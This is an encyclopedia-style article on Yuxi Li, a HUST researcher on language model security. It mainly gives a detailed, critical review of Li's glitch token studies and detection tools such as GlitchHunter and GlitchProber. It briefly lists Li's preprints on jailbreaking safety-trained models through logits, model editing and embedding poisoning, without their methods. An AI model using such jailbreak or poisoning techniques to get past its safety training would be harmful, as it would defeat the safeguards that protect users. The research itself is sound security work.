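# Yuxi Li, researcher on large language model security at Huazhong University of Science and Technology

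## Who Yuxi Li is and what Li has published

Yuxi Li researches the security of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, at Huazhong University of Science and Technology (HUST) in Wuhan, China. Li's best-known paper, *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), is about "glitch tokens", entries in a model's vocabulary that the model cannot handle properly. Even when asked only to repeat one, the model may misspell it, produce random characters or answer about something else. Li and colleagues sorted these tokens into types and built GlitchHunter, a program that finds them faster than checking the whole vocabulary would.

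Glitch tokens first came up on the discussion website LessWrong, before Li studied them. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which Li co-wrote, recounts this origin and how strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "petertodd" derailed older models like GPT-2. Li and colleagues claim to have made the first comprehensive study of the subject, and *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on hidden messages and marks in machine-written text, also credits them with it. *GlitchPatch* (October 2026), a paper on repairing glitch tokens, cites *GlitchProber*.

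Very little about Li personally is public, so the papers have to carry most of the account. They take a few ideas for granted.

### Tokens, embeddings and safety training

A language model does not work on letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks such as words or parts of words, and it can only use chunks from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Li and colleagues use the unfinished sentence "Jack is a boy, Jane is a" as their example. A typical tokenizer would cut it into eight tokens:

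Jack | is | a | boy | , | Jane | is | a

Many tokenizers treat a space as part of the word that follows it, so "boy" with a space in front and "boy" without one can be separate entries in the vocabulary. They are then different inputs to the model, even though they mean the same thing to a human reader.

Next, the model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers unique to that token. It uses these numbers to calculate the probability of each entry in the vocabulary being the next token. In the example, a likely choice is "girl", which the tokenizer turns back into text.

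In the models on which Li and colleagues tested GlitchHunter, a token's embedding was a list of up to 5,120 numbers. These numbers can be treated as coordinates that place the token at a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. GlitchHunter relies on how close tokens are to each other in this space, because glitch tokens tend to cluster.

Vocabularies are also long, with 32,000 entries in the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2 models and 100,260 in that of OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers usually build them with byte pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from single bytes (roughly, characters), finds the neighboring pair that appears most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new entry, and repeats until the list is as long as the developers want. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. Because the algorithm selects entries only by frequency, an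 odd string such as a username gets its own entry if it is common in that text.

In safety training, developers take a model that already predicts text well and train it further to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help building a weapon. The refusals depend on the same internal numbers as everything else the model has learned. Researchers call a method of getting past these refusals a jailbreak, and the word appears in the titles of two of Li's papers.

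### Affiliation and career

Both of Li's published papers list HUST as Li's affiliation, as does Li's profile for FSE 2024, the software engineering conference in Porto de Galinhas, Brazil, where the glitch token study appeared in July 2024. Apart from the affiliation, the profile, dated 16 April 2024, contains only Li's name, country, a link to an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and the title of the study, which is listed twice. Li's general profile, Researchr's *Yuxi Li*, shows that the study was in both the research papers track and the posters track, which explains the repetition.

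Li's degrees, supervisor, job title and present position are not public. Neither is the school or department within HUST.

Li may be a doctoral student supervised by Kailong Wang of HUST, but this is a guess. First authors in computer science are often doctoral students, and the corresponding author, who answers questions about a paper, is often their supervisor. Kailong Wang is the corresponding author on both of Li's published papers. But a master's student, a research assistant or a postdoctoral researcher could also be first author. Haoyu Wang, a HUST professor and another regular co-author, marks student authors in a list of selected publications, but the list includes none of Li's papers.

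The glitch token study has ten authors. Three, including Li, were at HUST, four (Yi Liu, Gelei Deng, Ling Shi and Yang Liu) were at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, two were at Virginia Tech in the United States and one was at UNSW in Sydney. There is no sign that Li ever studied or held a post at NTU, though the four co-authors there make it easy to place Li in Singapore by mistake.

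### The people Li works with

Most of Li's collaborators had worked together before Li joined them. According to *Kailong Wang 0001*, a page in the computer science bibliography dblp (the number separates this Wang from five others), a team that included Yi Liu, Gelei Deng and both Wangs released "Jailbreaker", a preprint on automated attacks against chatbots, in July 2023. Seven of the preprint's nine authors also worked on the glitch token study released the following spring, along with Li, Ling Shi and Wenjia Song. Shi had been writing papers with Kailong Wang since 2018. Li therefore seems to have joined a group that already knew how to attack language models, and to have led its move to glitch tokens.

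Kailong Wang, an associate professor at HUST who came from the National University of Singapore, is the only person who co-wrote every paper listed below with Li. Wang's other work deals with testing language models and with flaws in ordinary software.

Haoyu Wang has been a full professor at HUST since January 2022 and heads the SECURITY PRIDE research group ("Security, Privacy, and Dependability in Emerging Software Systems"). The group studies phone apps, blockchains, online crime and, more recently, language models. Wang is the last author of the glitch token study and of GlitchProber, a position that often goes to a senior researcher. There is no record of whether Li belongs to the group.

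A footnote in the glitch token study lists Li and Yi Liu as co-first authors with equal contribution, though Li's name comes first. Gelei Deng, the third author, was earlier the first author on "Jailbreaker", which appeared at a major security conference in 2024 under the title "MASTERKEY".

Liu and Deng are not co-authors on Li's papers after May 2024. Zhibo Zhang of HUST, who is listed first on GlitchProber, is on all of these later papers, and Ling Shi is the only NTU researcher still among Li's co-authors.

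### The papers

Li's main publications are four papers from 2024. Two are conference papers about glitch tokens. The other two are preprints, which researchers post online themselves, about weaknesses in safety training. *Lockpicking LLMs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a jailbreak based on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each candidate for the next token. *Model-Editing-Based Jailbreak against Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one that alters the model itself.

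Two more preprints followed in 2025, with a Yuxi Li further down the author list. They are also about bypassing safety training, this time through a model's embeddings.

| Paper | Date | Venue | Li's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* | July 2024 (preprint in April) | FSE 2024 | First of ten, equal with Yi Liu |
| *Lockpicking LLMs* | May 2024 | Preprint | First of seven |
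| *GlitchProber* | October 2024 (preprint in August) | ASE 2024 | Third of nine, one of three equal first authors |
| *Model-Editing-Based Jailbreak* | December 2024 | Preprint | First of five |
| *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* | July 2025 | Preprint | Second of six |
| *Embedding Poisoning* | September 2025 | Preprint | Third of five |

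GlitchProber lists Li third but marks Zhibo Zhang, Wuxia Bai and Li as equal first authors, so Li is among the people who contributed most to both conference papers.

FSE (Foundations of Software Engineering) and ASE (Automated Software Engineering) are conferences about building and testing programs, not about machine learning. These papers fit there because they treat a glitch token much as a software tester treats a bug. They define the fault, sort the cases, present a tool to find them, and measure how many the tool misses.

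A database may list the same paper by Li twice. Kailong Wang's dblp record, for example, has separate entries for the preprint and the conference version of each glitch token paper. It lists the four jailbreak papers only as preprints. The record dates from 28 October 2025, so it could not include anything newer.

### Telling Li apart from other researchers

Several computer science researchers are named Yuxi Li. The surest way to find the right one is by ORCID, a permanent number that identifies a researcher independently of their name. The published glitch token study lists Li's ORCID as 0009-0008-8032-3841. GlitchProber lists the same HUST contact address for Li as that study, which links both papers to the same person.

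Names alone would be an unreliable way to identify even Li's co-authors. Gelei Deng's web page for the study by Li and colleagues lists Ling Shi as "Liming Shi" and Wenjia Song as "Wenyuan Song".

The co-author lists are strong evidence that this Yuxi Li wrote the 2024 preprints. Five of Li's six co-authors on the May preprint had just written the glitch token study with Li, and all four co-authors on the December preprint had worked on GlitchProber. The evidence for the July 2025 preprint is nearly as strong, since Li's co-authors were those same four people and one newcomer, Shuai Yuan. The evidence is weakest for the September 2025 preprint. Only two of its four other authors, Zhibo Zhang and Kailong Wang, had written with Li in 2024, but a third, Yuan, co-wrote the July preprint, so this is very probably the same Li.

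The person most likely to be confused with Li is another AI researcher named Yuxi Li, who wrote "Deep Reinforcement Learning: An Overview", a 2017 survey of how programs learn by trial and error. That Yuxi Li published further surveys in 2018, 2019 and 2022. Their co-authors and subjects do not overlap with those of the HUST group.

Another Yuxi Li also works in security, so the two are easy to confuse. That researcher writes with Fucai Zhou, mainly on searchable encryption, which lets a server search files it cannot read. Their joint papers run from 2013 to 2023 and are not about language models. A third Yuxi Li publishes with Weiyao Lin on computer vision topics such as detecting actions in video.

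Yuxi Ling, who studies browser extensions, has been a co-author of Kailong Wang since 2021. dblp lists Li and Ling as separate people, but because of their similar names, someone skimming Wang's publication list could credit Li with Ling's papers.

The confusion over Li's name is worst on dblp. The database's page *Yuxi Li* pools papers not yet assigned to anyone and carries a notice that it is "not intended to be the bibliography of an actual person". A version whose newest entries date from 2024 listed 131 papers, including work on lunar soil radar and on diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Only one, the preprint of the glitch token study, is recognizably by the Li of HUST, so the page can't be used to count Li's publications or trace Li's career.

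Kailong Wang's record is much cleaner than the pooled page, and it includes all six papers in the table. Li wrote at least those six and may have written others without Wang. Any such papers would be missing from Wang's record and hard to tell from other people's on the pooled page.

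## What the 2024 glitch token study did and found

### The LessWrong posts of 2023

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found glitch tokens by accident in January 2023, while working at SERI-MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. They had grouped tokens with nearby embeddings in GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-J, and expected to find a relevant word at the middle of each group. Instead, the same few odd strings kept turning up, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " attRot" and "cloneembedreportprint". When they asked ChatGPT about these strings, it could not repeat them, and gave back " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute".

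Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, then tested the whole vocabulary. They asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, which left a few thousand suspects. They then asked ChatGPT to repeat the suspects in lists of 50, which narrowed them to 374. They judged about 133 "truly weird", because the models stalled, insulted the user or answered with an unrelated word. The other 241 were "merely confused". Many of these were pieces of familiar words that ChatGPT completed, such as "bsite", which it repeated as "website".

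Their tentative explanation was that OpenAI built the vocabulary from raw web pages but trained the models on more carefully chosen text. A string common in the raw pages but missing from the training text would have its own token, yet the model would have almost no chance to learn what the token meant.

Readers soon found evidence for this. In comments under *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, they traced several of the strings to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upward together, one number per post. SolidGoldMagikarp was one member's username. Some members had posted tens of thousands of bare numbers, the sort of text a developer would filter out before training. In *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, Watkins and Rumbelow traced other tokens to computer game logs and the code behind online shops.

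OpenAI patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, but the newer and larger vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had its own glitch tokens. Adam Yedidia reported some in *SmartyHeaderCode*. In May 2023 Martin Fell searched 28,000 entries of that vocabulary and reported the results in *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 "Unspeakable" Glitch Tokens*. Fell sorted them into four categories: word endings that ChatGPT completed, tokens it could repeat but not spell, tokens it could hardly repeat, and tokens it read as a different word each time.

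### Was it the first comprehensive study?

Li and colleagues submitted their study in September 2023 and cited five LessWrong posts in it. The study's breadth best supports their claim that it was the first comprehensive one. The LessWrong posts had mainly covered OpenAI's models and GPT-J, with methods that changed from post to post, whereas Li and colleagues ran the same tests on seven models from several developers.

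The study's claim to novelty is weaker on other points. Rumbelow and Watkins had already tested a whole vocabulary. Fell had published a set of categories, though Li and colleagues write that no taxonomy of glitch tokens existed. One of the five symptoms Li and colleagues list, "hallucinatory completion", has the same name as a category of responses in Rumbelow and Watkins's work.

Some of the study's examples also overlap with earlier reports. Li and colleagues report that Text-Davinci-003, an OpenAI model, repeated the Magikarp token as "Distribute". Users had noticed this by 2 February 2023 in the thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023). Li and colleagues also report that the model spelled "oreAndOnline" as "N-E-S-T-A-R-D". Rumbelow and Watkins had published the same output, but from a different GPT-3 model that they had asked to repeat the string, not spell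 it. The two models are related, so both may well have produced it.

The main competing academic study is Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp*, which also offers a "comprehensive analysis". It appeared on 8 May 2024, a few weeks after the preprint by Li and colleagues. Land and Bartolo looked for under-trained tokens, meaning vocabulary entries that rarely or never appeared in a model's training data, while Li and colleagues counted any token that a model handled wrongly, whatever the reason.

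### The "TheNitrome" example

To show how small a change can set off a glitch, Li and colleagues asked Text-Davinci-003 what we know about "The Nitrome". The response described a game studio in London, founded in 2004. When they deleted the space and asked about "TheNitrome", the response described curry as a dish from the Indian subcontinent, served with rice or bread.

The tokenizer splits the studio's name into two familiar pieces, " Nit" and "rome", when a space separates it from "The", but treats " TheNitrome" as a single token.

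The token " TheNitrome" exists because of another r/counting member, TheNitromeFan. Byte pair encoding builds longer tokens by merging shorter ones, so it had to create " TheNitrome" before it could add "Fan". The two tokens are numbers 42,089 and 42,090 in the vocabulary. *A new class of glitch tokens*, a later LessWrong post, treats such close numbers as a sign that the shorter string rarely appeared without the longer one. If so, the model nearly always received the full username as a single token and had little chance to learn the fragment.

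This example is a single exchange, and Li and colleagues did not ask models to explain what tokens mean when counting glitch tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins had already included this token in their list.

### How the study worked

Li and colleagues tested three OpenAI models (Text-Davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4), two Meta models (Llama2-7b-chat and Llama2-13b-chat), Mistral-7b-Instruct and Vicuna-13b. All seven are now old, so the results describe how models behaved in 2023 and early 2024.

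These models probably used four tokenizers, although Li and colleagues count three, with 32,000, 50,257 and 100,260 entries, or 182,517 tokens in all. They list Mistral-7b-Instruct under the Llama tokenizer, but models that share a tokenizer should split the same dataset into the same number of tokens. For one dataset, they report 4,679,054 tokens for Mistral-7b-Instruct and 4,861,603 for each of the Llama and Vicuna models.

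The study tested each model on a token with three proxy tasks, which were repeating the token, spelling it with hyphens between the letters, and counting its characters. For "Hello", the right answers are "Hello", "H-e-l-l-o" and 5. Each prompt began with three solved examples and ended with the start of an answer, such as "Of course! Here is the repeated string", to keep the model from refusing.

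In one of the solved examples as printed, the requested string of punctuation includes a dollar sign, but the answer leaves it out. This may only be a typesetting error. If the models saw the same mistake, the example was a poor guide to copying punctuation, which makes up a large part of the results.

Li and colleagues ran each experiment five times with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, set to 0. Repeating the runs was sensible because Rumbelow and Watkins had found that glitch tokens could produce varying answers even at temperature 0. But Li and colleagues do not explain how they classified a token when the five runs gave different results.

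### The glitch score

The formal definition starts from a simple idea: a glitch token makes a model do worse at its tasks. Ideally, the score would cover every possible task and every way of wording it. As that is impossible, Li and colleagues add up the results on a few proxy tasks:

C(t) = −Σₛ Σₚ Per(t)

Here t is the token, s runs over the tasks and p over the prompts for each task. Per(t) is 1 if the model gives the expected answer and 0 if it does not. With three tasks and one prompt for each, the glitch score C(t) is minus the number of tasks passed. Li and colleagues set the threshold at −2, so a token with that score or higher counts as a glitch token.

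| Tasks passed | Glitch score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | Normal token |
| 2 | −2 | Glitch token |
| 1 | −1 | Glitch token |
| 0 | 0 | Glitch token |

Under this definition, a single failure is enough to make a token a glitch token, provided that the instructions were clear to both people and the model and that the model did not refuse on safety or privacy grounds.

### What Li and colleagues found

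The study identified 7,895 glitch tokens, about 4.3% of the 182,517 tokens. Three authors sorted them by hand into five types, first separately and then together. They sorted the models' faulty responses the same way. Their agreement was about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The types are based on what a token looks like. This table shows each type's share of each model's glitch tokens, with a range for the four models listed under the Llama tokenizer.

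| Type | Example | Text-Davinci-003 | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | Llama-type models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word token (common words run together) | "ByPrimaryKey" | 8% | 4% | 3% | 20–26% |
| Letter token (letters that form no word) | "davidjl" | 26% | 6% | 6% | 18–27% |
| Character token (no letters at all) | "]!=" | 36% | 44% | 48% | 5–13% |
| Letter-character token (letters mixed with symbols) | "\GeneratedValue" | 17% | 40% | 35% | 2–5% |
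| Special token (characters outside the basic English set) | "réalis" | 13% | 6% | 8% | 37–46% |

"davidjl" is another truncated r/counting username. Li and colleagues cite it as a glitch token of Llama2-13b-chat in one place and of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo in another. The second attribution is more believable because the programmer Simon Willison also recorded GPT-4, another OpenAI model, misreading " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL".

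Li and colleagues do not report how common each type is among normal tokens, so the shares do not show which types are most likely to fail. Special tokens have the largest share in the Llama-type models, but this could be because those vocabularies have more entries with accents or non-Latin letters.

The symptoms describe what the model does. The next table gives each symptom's share of the faulty responses in the repeating and spelling tasks, as a range across the seven models.

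| Symptom | Example | Repeating | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | Llama2-13b-chat repeated "wurden" as "werden" | 2–27% | 26–47% |
| Incapability | GPT-4 refused to repeat a slur | 0–1% | 0–3% |
| Hallucinatory completion | GPT-3.5-turbo repeated " davidjl" as "justice" | 1–16% | 3–18% |
| Question repetition | GPT-3.5-turbo answered "BundleOrNil" with only the stock opening from the prompt | 16–28% | 18–35% |
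| Random characters | Mistral-7b-Instruct repeated "}}^" as "^^^^" | 30–80% | 8–47% |

Random characters were the most common symptom in every model when the task was to repeat the token. In spelling, five of the seven models mostly made spelling mistakes. Only GPT-4 showed incapability. The counting task can't be used to compare symptoms, because Li and colleagues classed every wrong count as a hallucinatory completion. Responses to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal tokens, and a few were abusive.

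The models often failed on different tokens. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 shared 1,827 glitch tokens, an overlap of 65%. The two Llama 2 models shared only 1,070, or 34%, even though they had the same vocabulary and, according to Li and colleagues, the same training data. The researchers attributed this to the models' different sizes. But a token missing from the training data should cause failures in both models, so the low overlap suggests that many of these failures had another cause.

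Finally, Li and colleagues counted how often glitch tokens occur in three datasets that developers use to train chatbots. Alpaca-52k contains instructions with answers, and the two ShareGPT datasets contain conversations with ChatGPT. Averaged over the seven models, glitch tokens made up 3.39% of the tokens in Alpaca-52k, 2.09% in ShareGPT-52k and 2.22% in ShareGPT-90k. The figures for individual models ranged from 0.94% to 6.68%, with the highest for Vicuna-13b on Alpaca-52k.

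Li and colleagues take the 2% figure as proof that glitch tokens matter in practice. It is also a reason to doubt the definition of a glitch token. At that rate, one would turn up about once every 50 tokens, or several times on a page, and chatbots would have been unusable if each one derailed a model the way " TheNitrome" did.

### Does one failed task make a glitch token?

A spelling or counting error probably does not mean that a token is defective, because a model receives tokens rather than letters and can misspell or miscount a word it otherwise understands well. The study's examples include several ordinary words. Llama2-7b-chat gave the length of "Bitmap" as 7 instead of 6, and GPT-3.5-turbo spelled "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", perhaps because the prompt had just mentioned hyphens.

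The study lacks a baseline. Li and colleagues write that the models answered correctly when given normal tokens, but this is true by definition, since a normal token is one that passes all three tasks. Rumbelow and Watkins included a baseline in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), for which they asked three models to repeat 85 suspect tokens and 100 ordinary English words. GPT-J repeated all 100 words but only 17 of the suspect tokens, which is a convincing gap. The smallest GPT-2 model repeated 18 of the suspect tokens, but it also failed to repeat 18 of the ordinary words. Under a rule that one failure is enough, those 18 words would count as glitch tokens.

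The one-failure rule also covers the word pieces that Rumbelow and Watkins had set aside as merely confused. GPT-3.5-turbo repeated "romatic" as "romantic", a mix-up much like that of "bsite" and "website". Yedidia had also warned of this problem, noting that an automated search flagged many tokens that the model had failed to repeat "for an uninteresting reason".

Land and Bartolo found that under-trained tokens usually made up only 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary, and in Llama2 7B they confirmed 20 of 639 candidates. Li and colleagues' detection results imply about 2,300 glitch tokens in the chat version of that model, over a hundred times as many. The two studies measured different things, so their numbers don't contradict each other, but the gap is so large that most of the glitch tokens in the Llama models were probably not under-trained tokens of the kind Land and Bartolo studied.

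It is also unclear which test produced the 7,895. Li and colleagues write in their list of contributions that they found these tokens "using our repetition task", but in the methods section they write that failing any of the three tasks was enough to count as a glitch token. Both statements are in the preprint and the published version. The threshold of −2 fits only the any-task rule, so they more likely used that one. A repetition test alone would have left out every word that a model merely miscounted, and the paper does not include the number of tokens that failed only the counting task.

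Li and colleagues also treat refusals inconsistently. Their conditions count a response only if the model raises no safety objection, yet they list GPT-4's refusal to repeat a slur as an example of the symptom they call "incapability". This affects few tokens, because incapability was rare even in GPT-4.

In their section on threats to validity, Li and colleagues also name possible bias in the manual sorting, settings they chose by trial, and the unpredictability of the models. To address these, they had three people sort the data independently, published the settings, and used temperature 0 with five repeats. These steps make the results more consistent, but miscounting "Bitmap" five times still shows only that a model counts badly.

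## How glitch tokens are detected and repaired

The most direct way to find a model's glitch tokens is to test every entry in its vocabulary, but this is slow. Running three proxy tasks on each of a Llama 2 model's 32,000 entries takes 96,000 prompts, and the model has to generate each answer one token at a time. Full passes took Li and colleagues between 4 and 11 hours for each of eight open-weight models. Larger vocabularies take longer, and Zhang and colleagues needed about 60 hours for Gemma-2b-it, which has 256,000 entries.

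Li and colleagues also write that a full search "typically takes over a week", which doesn't match their timings. They may have meant the total for all the models, since five repeats on eight models at six hours per run would take ten days.

### GlitchHunter

GlitchHunter tests only a sample of the vocabulary and uses the results to decide where to look next. This works if glitch tokens lie close together in embedding space. Li and colleagues noticed this clustering when they reduced the embeddings of Llama2-7b-chat to two dimensions and plotted them. Most glitch tokens fell into dense patches.

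Such a plot is weak evidence, since reducing thousands of dimensions to two distorts distances. One of the study's baselines provides better evidence. Li and colleagues used K-means, a common clustering algorithm, to divide each vocabulary into 50 clusters, and picked the one nearest the center of the embedding space. On average, 30% of the tokens in that cluster were glitch tokens, compared with 3% in the whole vocabulary. But the cluster contained only a quarter of all glitch tokens.

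GlitchHunter works in four steps:

1. It builds a "token embedding graph", which links every token to its 50 nearest neighbors. Closer neighbors get stronger links.
2. It runs the Leiden algorithm, a method for finding groups in networks, to divide the graph into clusters of strongly linked tokens.
3. It picks 5% of the tokens in each cluster at random and tests them on the model. If none of them fails, it discards the whole cluster.
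4. It builds a new graph from the remaining tokens and starts again. It stops when a round discards nothing.

The strength of the link from token i to its neighbor j is:

W(i, j) = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here d(i, j) is the distance between the two tokens and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbor, so the nearest neighbor gets a weight of 1 and the weights of the others fall toward 0 with distance. GlitchHunter sets σᵢ, which controls how fast they fall, separately for each token so that the weights of its 50 neighbors add up to log₂(50), or about 5.6. This gives even a token in a sparse region some strong links.

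The following example uses ten invented tokens. Four are glitch tokens: "zxUser", "qqNode", "NilBlk" and "bluLst". The program tests one token per cluster to keep the example short.

| Round | Cluster | Token tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat, dog, horse | dog | Passes, so the cluster goes |
| 1 | red, blue, bluLst | red | Passes, so the cluster goes |
| 1 | zxUser, qqNode, NilBlk, lamp | qqNode | Fails, so the cluster stays |
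| 2 | zxUser, qqNode, NilBlk | zxUser | Fails, so the cluster stays |
| 2 | lamp | lamp | Passes, so the cluster goes |
| 3 | zxUser, qqNode, NilBlk | NilBlk | Fails, so the cluster stays and the search ends |

The program needed six tests instead of ten. All three tokens it reported are glitch tokens, so its precision is 100%. But it threw out a fourth glitch token, "bluLst", in the first round along with two normal color words, so its recall is only 75%.

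Sampling can also miss glitch tokens in real vocabularies. If a cluster of 100 tokens contains 3 glitch tokens, a random sample of 5 will miss all of them 86% of the time. If it contains 30, the sample will miss them all 16% of the time. GlitchHunter never goes back to a discarded cluster, so it should be good at finding dense groups of glitch tokens and bad at finding isolated ones.

The published pseudocode mistakenly keeps a cluster if the share of failures in the sample is at least the threshold. Li and colleagues set the threshold to 0, so this rule would keep every cluster and report the whole vocabulary. In the text, they write that the share must exceed the threshold, which makes more sense.

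### How well GlitchHunter works

Li and colleagues evaluated GlitchHunter on two GPT-2 models, two Llama 2 models, two ChatGLM models, Mistral-7b-Instruct and Vicuna-13b. They had no rival detector to compare it with, so they made up three simple baselines. These are the averages over the eight models:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random half of the vocabulary | 3.21% | 39.27% |
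| Random half without common English words | 7.34% | 30.54% |
| K-means cluster nearest the center | 30.14% | 24.43% |
| GlitchHunter | 99.44% | 63.20% |

Several headline figures don't quite match the results tables. Li and colleagues give GlitchHunter's precision as "up to 99.44%", but this is the average across eight models, seven of which reached 100%. They also write that GlitchHunter beat the baselines by up to 30.14% in precision and 39.27% in recall, but those are the best baselines' own scores. The actual leads were 69 and 24 percentage points.

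The 73.40% reduction in "queries" is a reduction in tokens processed, from 2.03 million to 0.54 million per model. The reported time saving of 80.22% is based on an average of 72 minutes for GlitchHunter, but the eight times in the table average almost 83 minutes. The saving is therefore about 77% compared with the full search, which took 365 minutes. Savings on individual models ranged from 48% on ChatGLM2-6b to 89% on ChatGLM-6b.

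The near-perfect precision is surprising because the procedure, as described, keeps a cluster after a single failure in the sample, so normal tokens should often remain at the end. The program probably tests the remaining tokens one by one before reporting them, although Li and colleagues don't mention this step.

The recall figures also have something wrong with them. A random half of the vocabulary should contain about half of the glitch tokens, especially when the result is averaged over 100 draws, as it was here, but the table lists 39%. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference, so GlitchHunter's 63.20% may also be wrong.

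If that recall figure is accurate, it is too low for anyone who wants to remove all glitch tokens from a vocabulary. In Llama2-7b-chat, GlitchHunter found about 1,490 of some 2,300 glitch tokens. Removing those would cut the share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary from 7.2% to 2.6%. In ChatGLM-6b it missed more than half. A full search of Llama2-7b-chat took five and a half hours, but a developer has to do it only once per model, so it is the better choice for this purpose. GlitchHunter is more useful for collecting a lot of glitch tokens quickly.

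### GlitchProber

In GlitchProber, Li's second paper on the subject, Zhang and colleagues studied what happens inside a model after it looks up a token's embedding. The model passes the token through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention weighs how much each earlier token matters for the current one. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. It calculates two lists of numbers, the "data" and the "gate", and multiplies each data value by the matching gate value, so a gate value near 0 blocks the data value.

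Zhang and colleagues recorded the attention weights, gates and data in Llama2-7b-chat for 6,425 glitch tokens and as many normal ones. The values varied much more among glitch tokens than among normal ones, especially from about layer 19 of 32 onward. They saw similar differences in Qwen-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

To detect glitch tokens, GlitchProber first asks the model to repeat each token in a random 10% of the vocabulary and labels the token by whether the model succeeds. It records the three signals for these tokens and condenses them to 75 numbers per token with principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. It then trains a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between glitch tokens and normal ones. For each remaining token, the model runs only one step of calculation, compared with about 20 for a full answer,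 and the classifier uses the token's signals to predict whether it is a glitch token. Finally, GlitchProber gives the repetition test to every token the classifier flags and clears those that pass.

This last step guarantees a precision of 100%, because GlitchProber reports only tokens that fail the test that defines a glitch token. Recall, the more informative figure, averaged 64.47% over five models. Testing more tokens at the start helped only a little. On Llama2-7b-chat, raising the sample from 10% to 70% of the vocabulary increased recall from 69% to 78% and the running time from 62 to 101 minutes.

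The paper's abstract gives an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.86, but the main comparison gives 0.78. The higher figure matches a separate experiment on GlitchProber's components, which may have used a larger sample. The time saving is also inconsistent, though here the claimed figure is lower than the one in the results. Zhang and colleagues write that GlitchProber saves about 40% of the time compared with existing methods, but in their table it averages about an hour and a half per model and GlitchHunter almost eight hours, a saving of over 80%.

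GlitchProber can also repair tokens by correcting the MLP values while the model runs. It looks for neurons, meaning individual positions in those lists of numbers, that are either active for more than 99% of normal tokens or inactive for all of them. When the model processes a glitch token, GlitchProber adds a fixed amount to the values of the first group and divides those of the second by a fixed factor. It calculates both adjustments from the average difference between glitch and normal tokens. In Llama2-7b-chat, it does this in layers 19 to 28, since changes very close to the output made the repair worse. It doesn't change attention, to avoid disturbing the relations between tokens.

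This method repaired 50.06% of glitch tokens on average, ranging from 38% in Mistral-7B-Instruct to 63% in Llama2-7b-chat. A simpler version that used the same preset adjustments for every model repaired 37%.

The repair lowered Llama2-7b-chat's score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, from 45.3% to 41.7%. The share of programming problems it solved on the first try fell by a fifth, from 12.9% to 10.3%, though Zhang and colleagues call the model's mathematics and coding "comparable" to the original. Their alternative, retraining the model on 3,000 examples of repeating strings, was much worse and cut its coding score to 0.9%.

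### Why the detectors' scores are hard to compare

Zhang and colleagues also ran GlitchHunter on their five models, where its average recall was 26.52%, far below the 63.20% in its own evaluation. Much of the drop on Llama2-7b-chat comes from how they counted glitch tokens. GlitchHunter found more of them in that model than before, 1,955 instead of about 1,490, but its recall fell from 65% to 30% because Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425 glitch tokens in the model, nearly three times as many as the 2024 study.

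The higher count is unexpected because Zhang and colleagues used only the repetition task, which gives a token fewer chances to fail than three tasks do. The difference is probably due to the wording of the prompt. Li and colleagues began each prompt with three solved examples, while the repetition prompt that Zhang and colleagues describe has none. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) got a third result for the same model, 4,743 glitch tokens (neither Li is Yuxi Li). They excluded 229 tokens that can't be tested properly and wrote the beginning of the model's answer for it.

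The number of glitch tokens found also depends on the choice of tasks. *GlitchPatch* tested every token in ten models on all three tasks. It found 265,098 glitch tokens that failed at least one task, but only 146,079 that failed the repetition task. On average, 22% of the larger group failed only the character-counting task.

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter rule and counted a token as a glitch token only if it failed three differently worded repetition prompts. GlitchHunter and GlitchProber both search for a pattern that researchers have seen in some models. Wu, Gao and colleagues argue that this approach may miss glitch tokens that don't fit the pattern, and that the pattern may not hold in models with a different design.

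Their own detector, GlitchMiner, looks for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write next. It asks the model to repeat a token and starts the answer, so that the next token should be the one in question. It then measures the entropy of the model's prediction:

H(t) = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability that the model gives to vocabulary entry v. If the model puts all its probability on one entry, the entropy is 0. If it is split evenly between four, the entropy is about 1.39.

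Calculating this for every token would again mean going through the whole vocabulary. GlitchMiner therefore starts from one token, takes its 32 nearest neighbors in embedding space, and estimates their entropy from the slope at the starting point. It tests the eight with the highest estimates and continues from the one whose true entropy is highest. GlitchMiner doesn't need glitch tokens to form clusters. It still uses distances between embeddings, but only because the estimates are more accurate over short distances.

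Wu and colleagues compared how many glitch tokens each method found among its first 1,000 candidates, averaged over ten models. GlitchMiner found 612.0. Land and Bartolo's method, which looks for unusually small embeddings, found 553.9, and GlitchHunter found 40.9.

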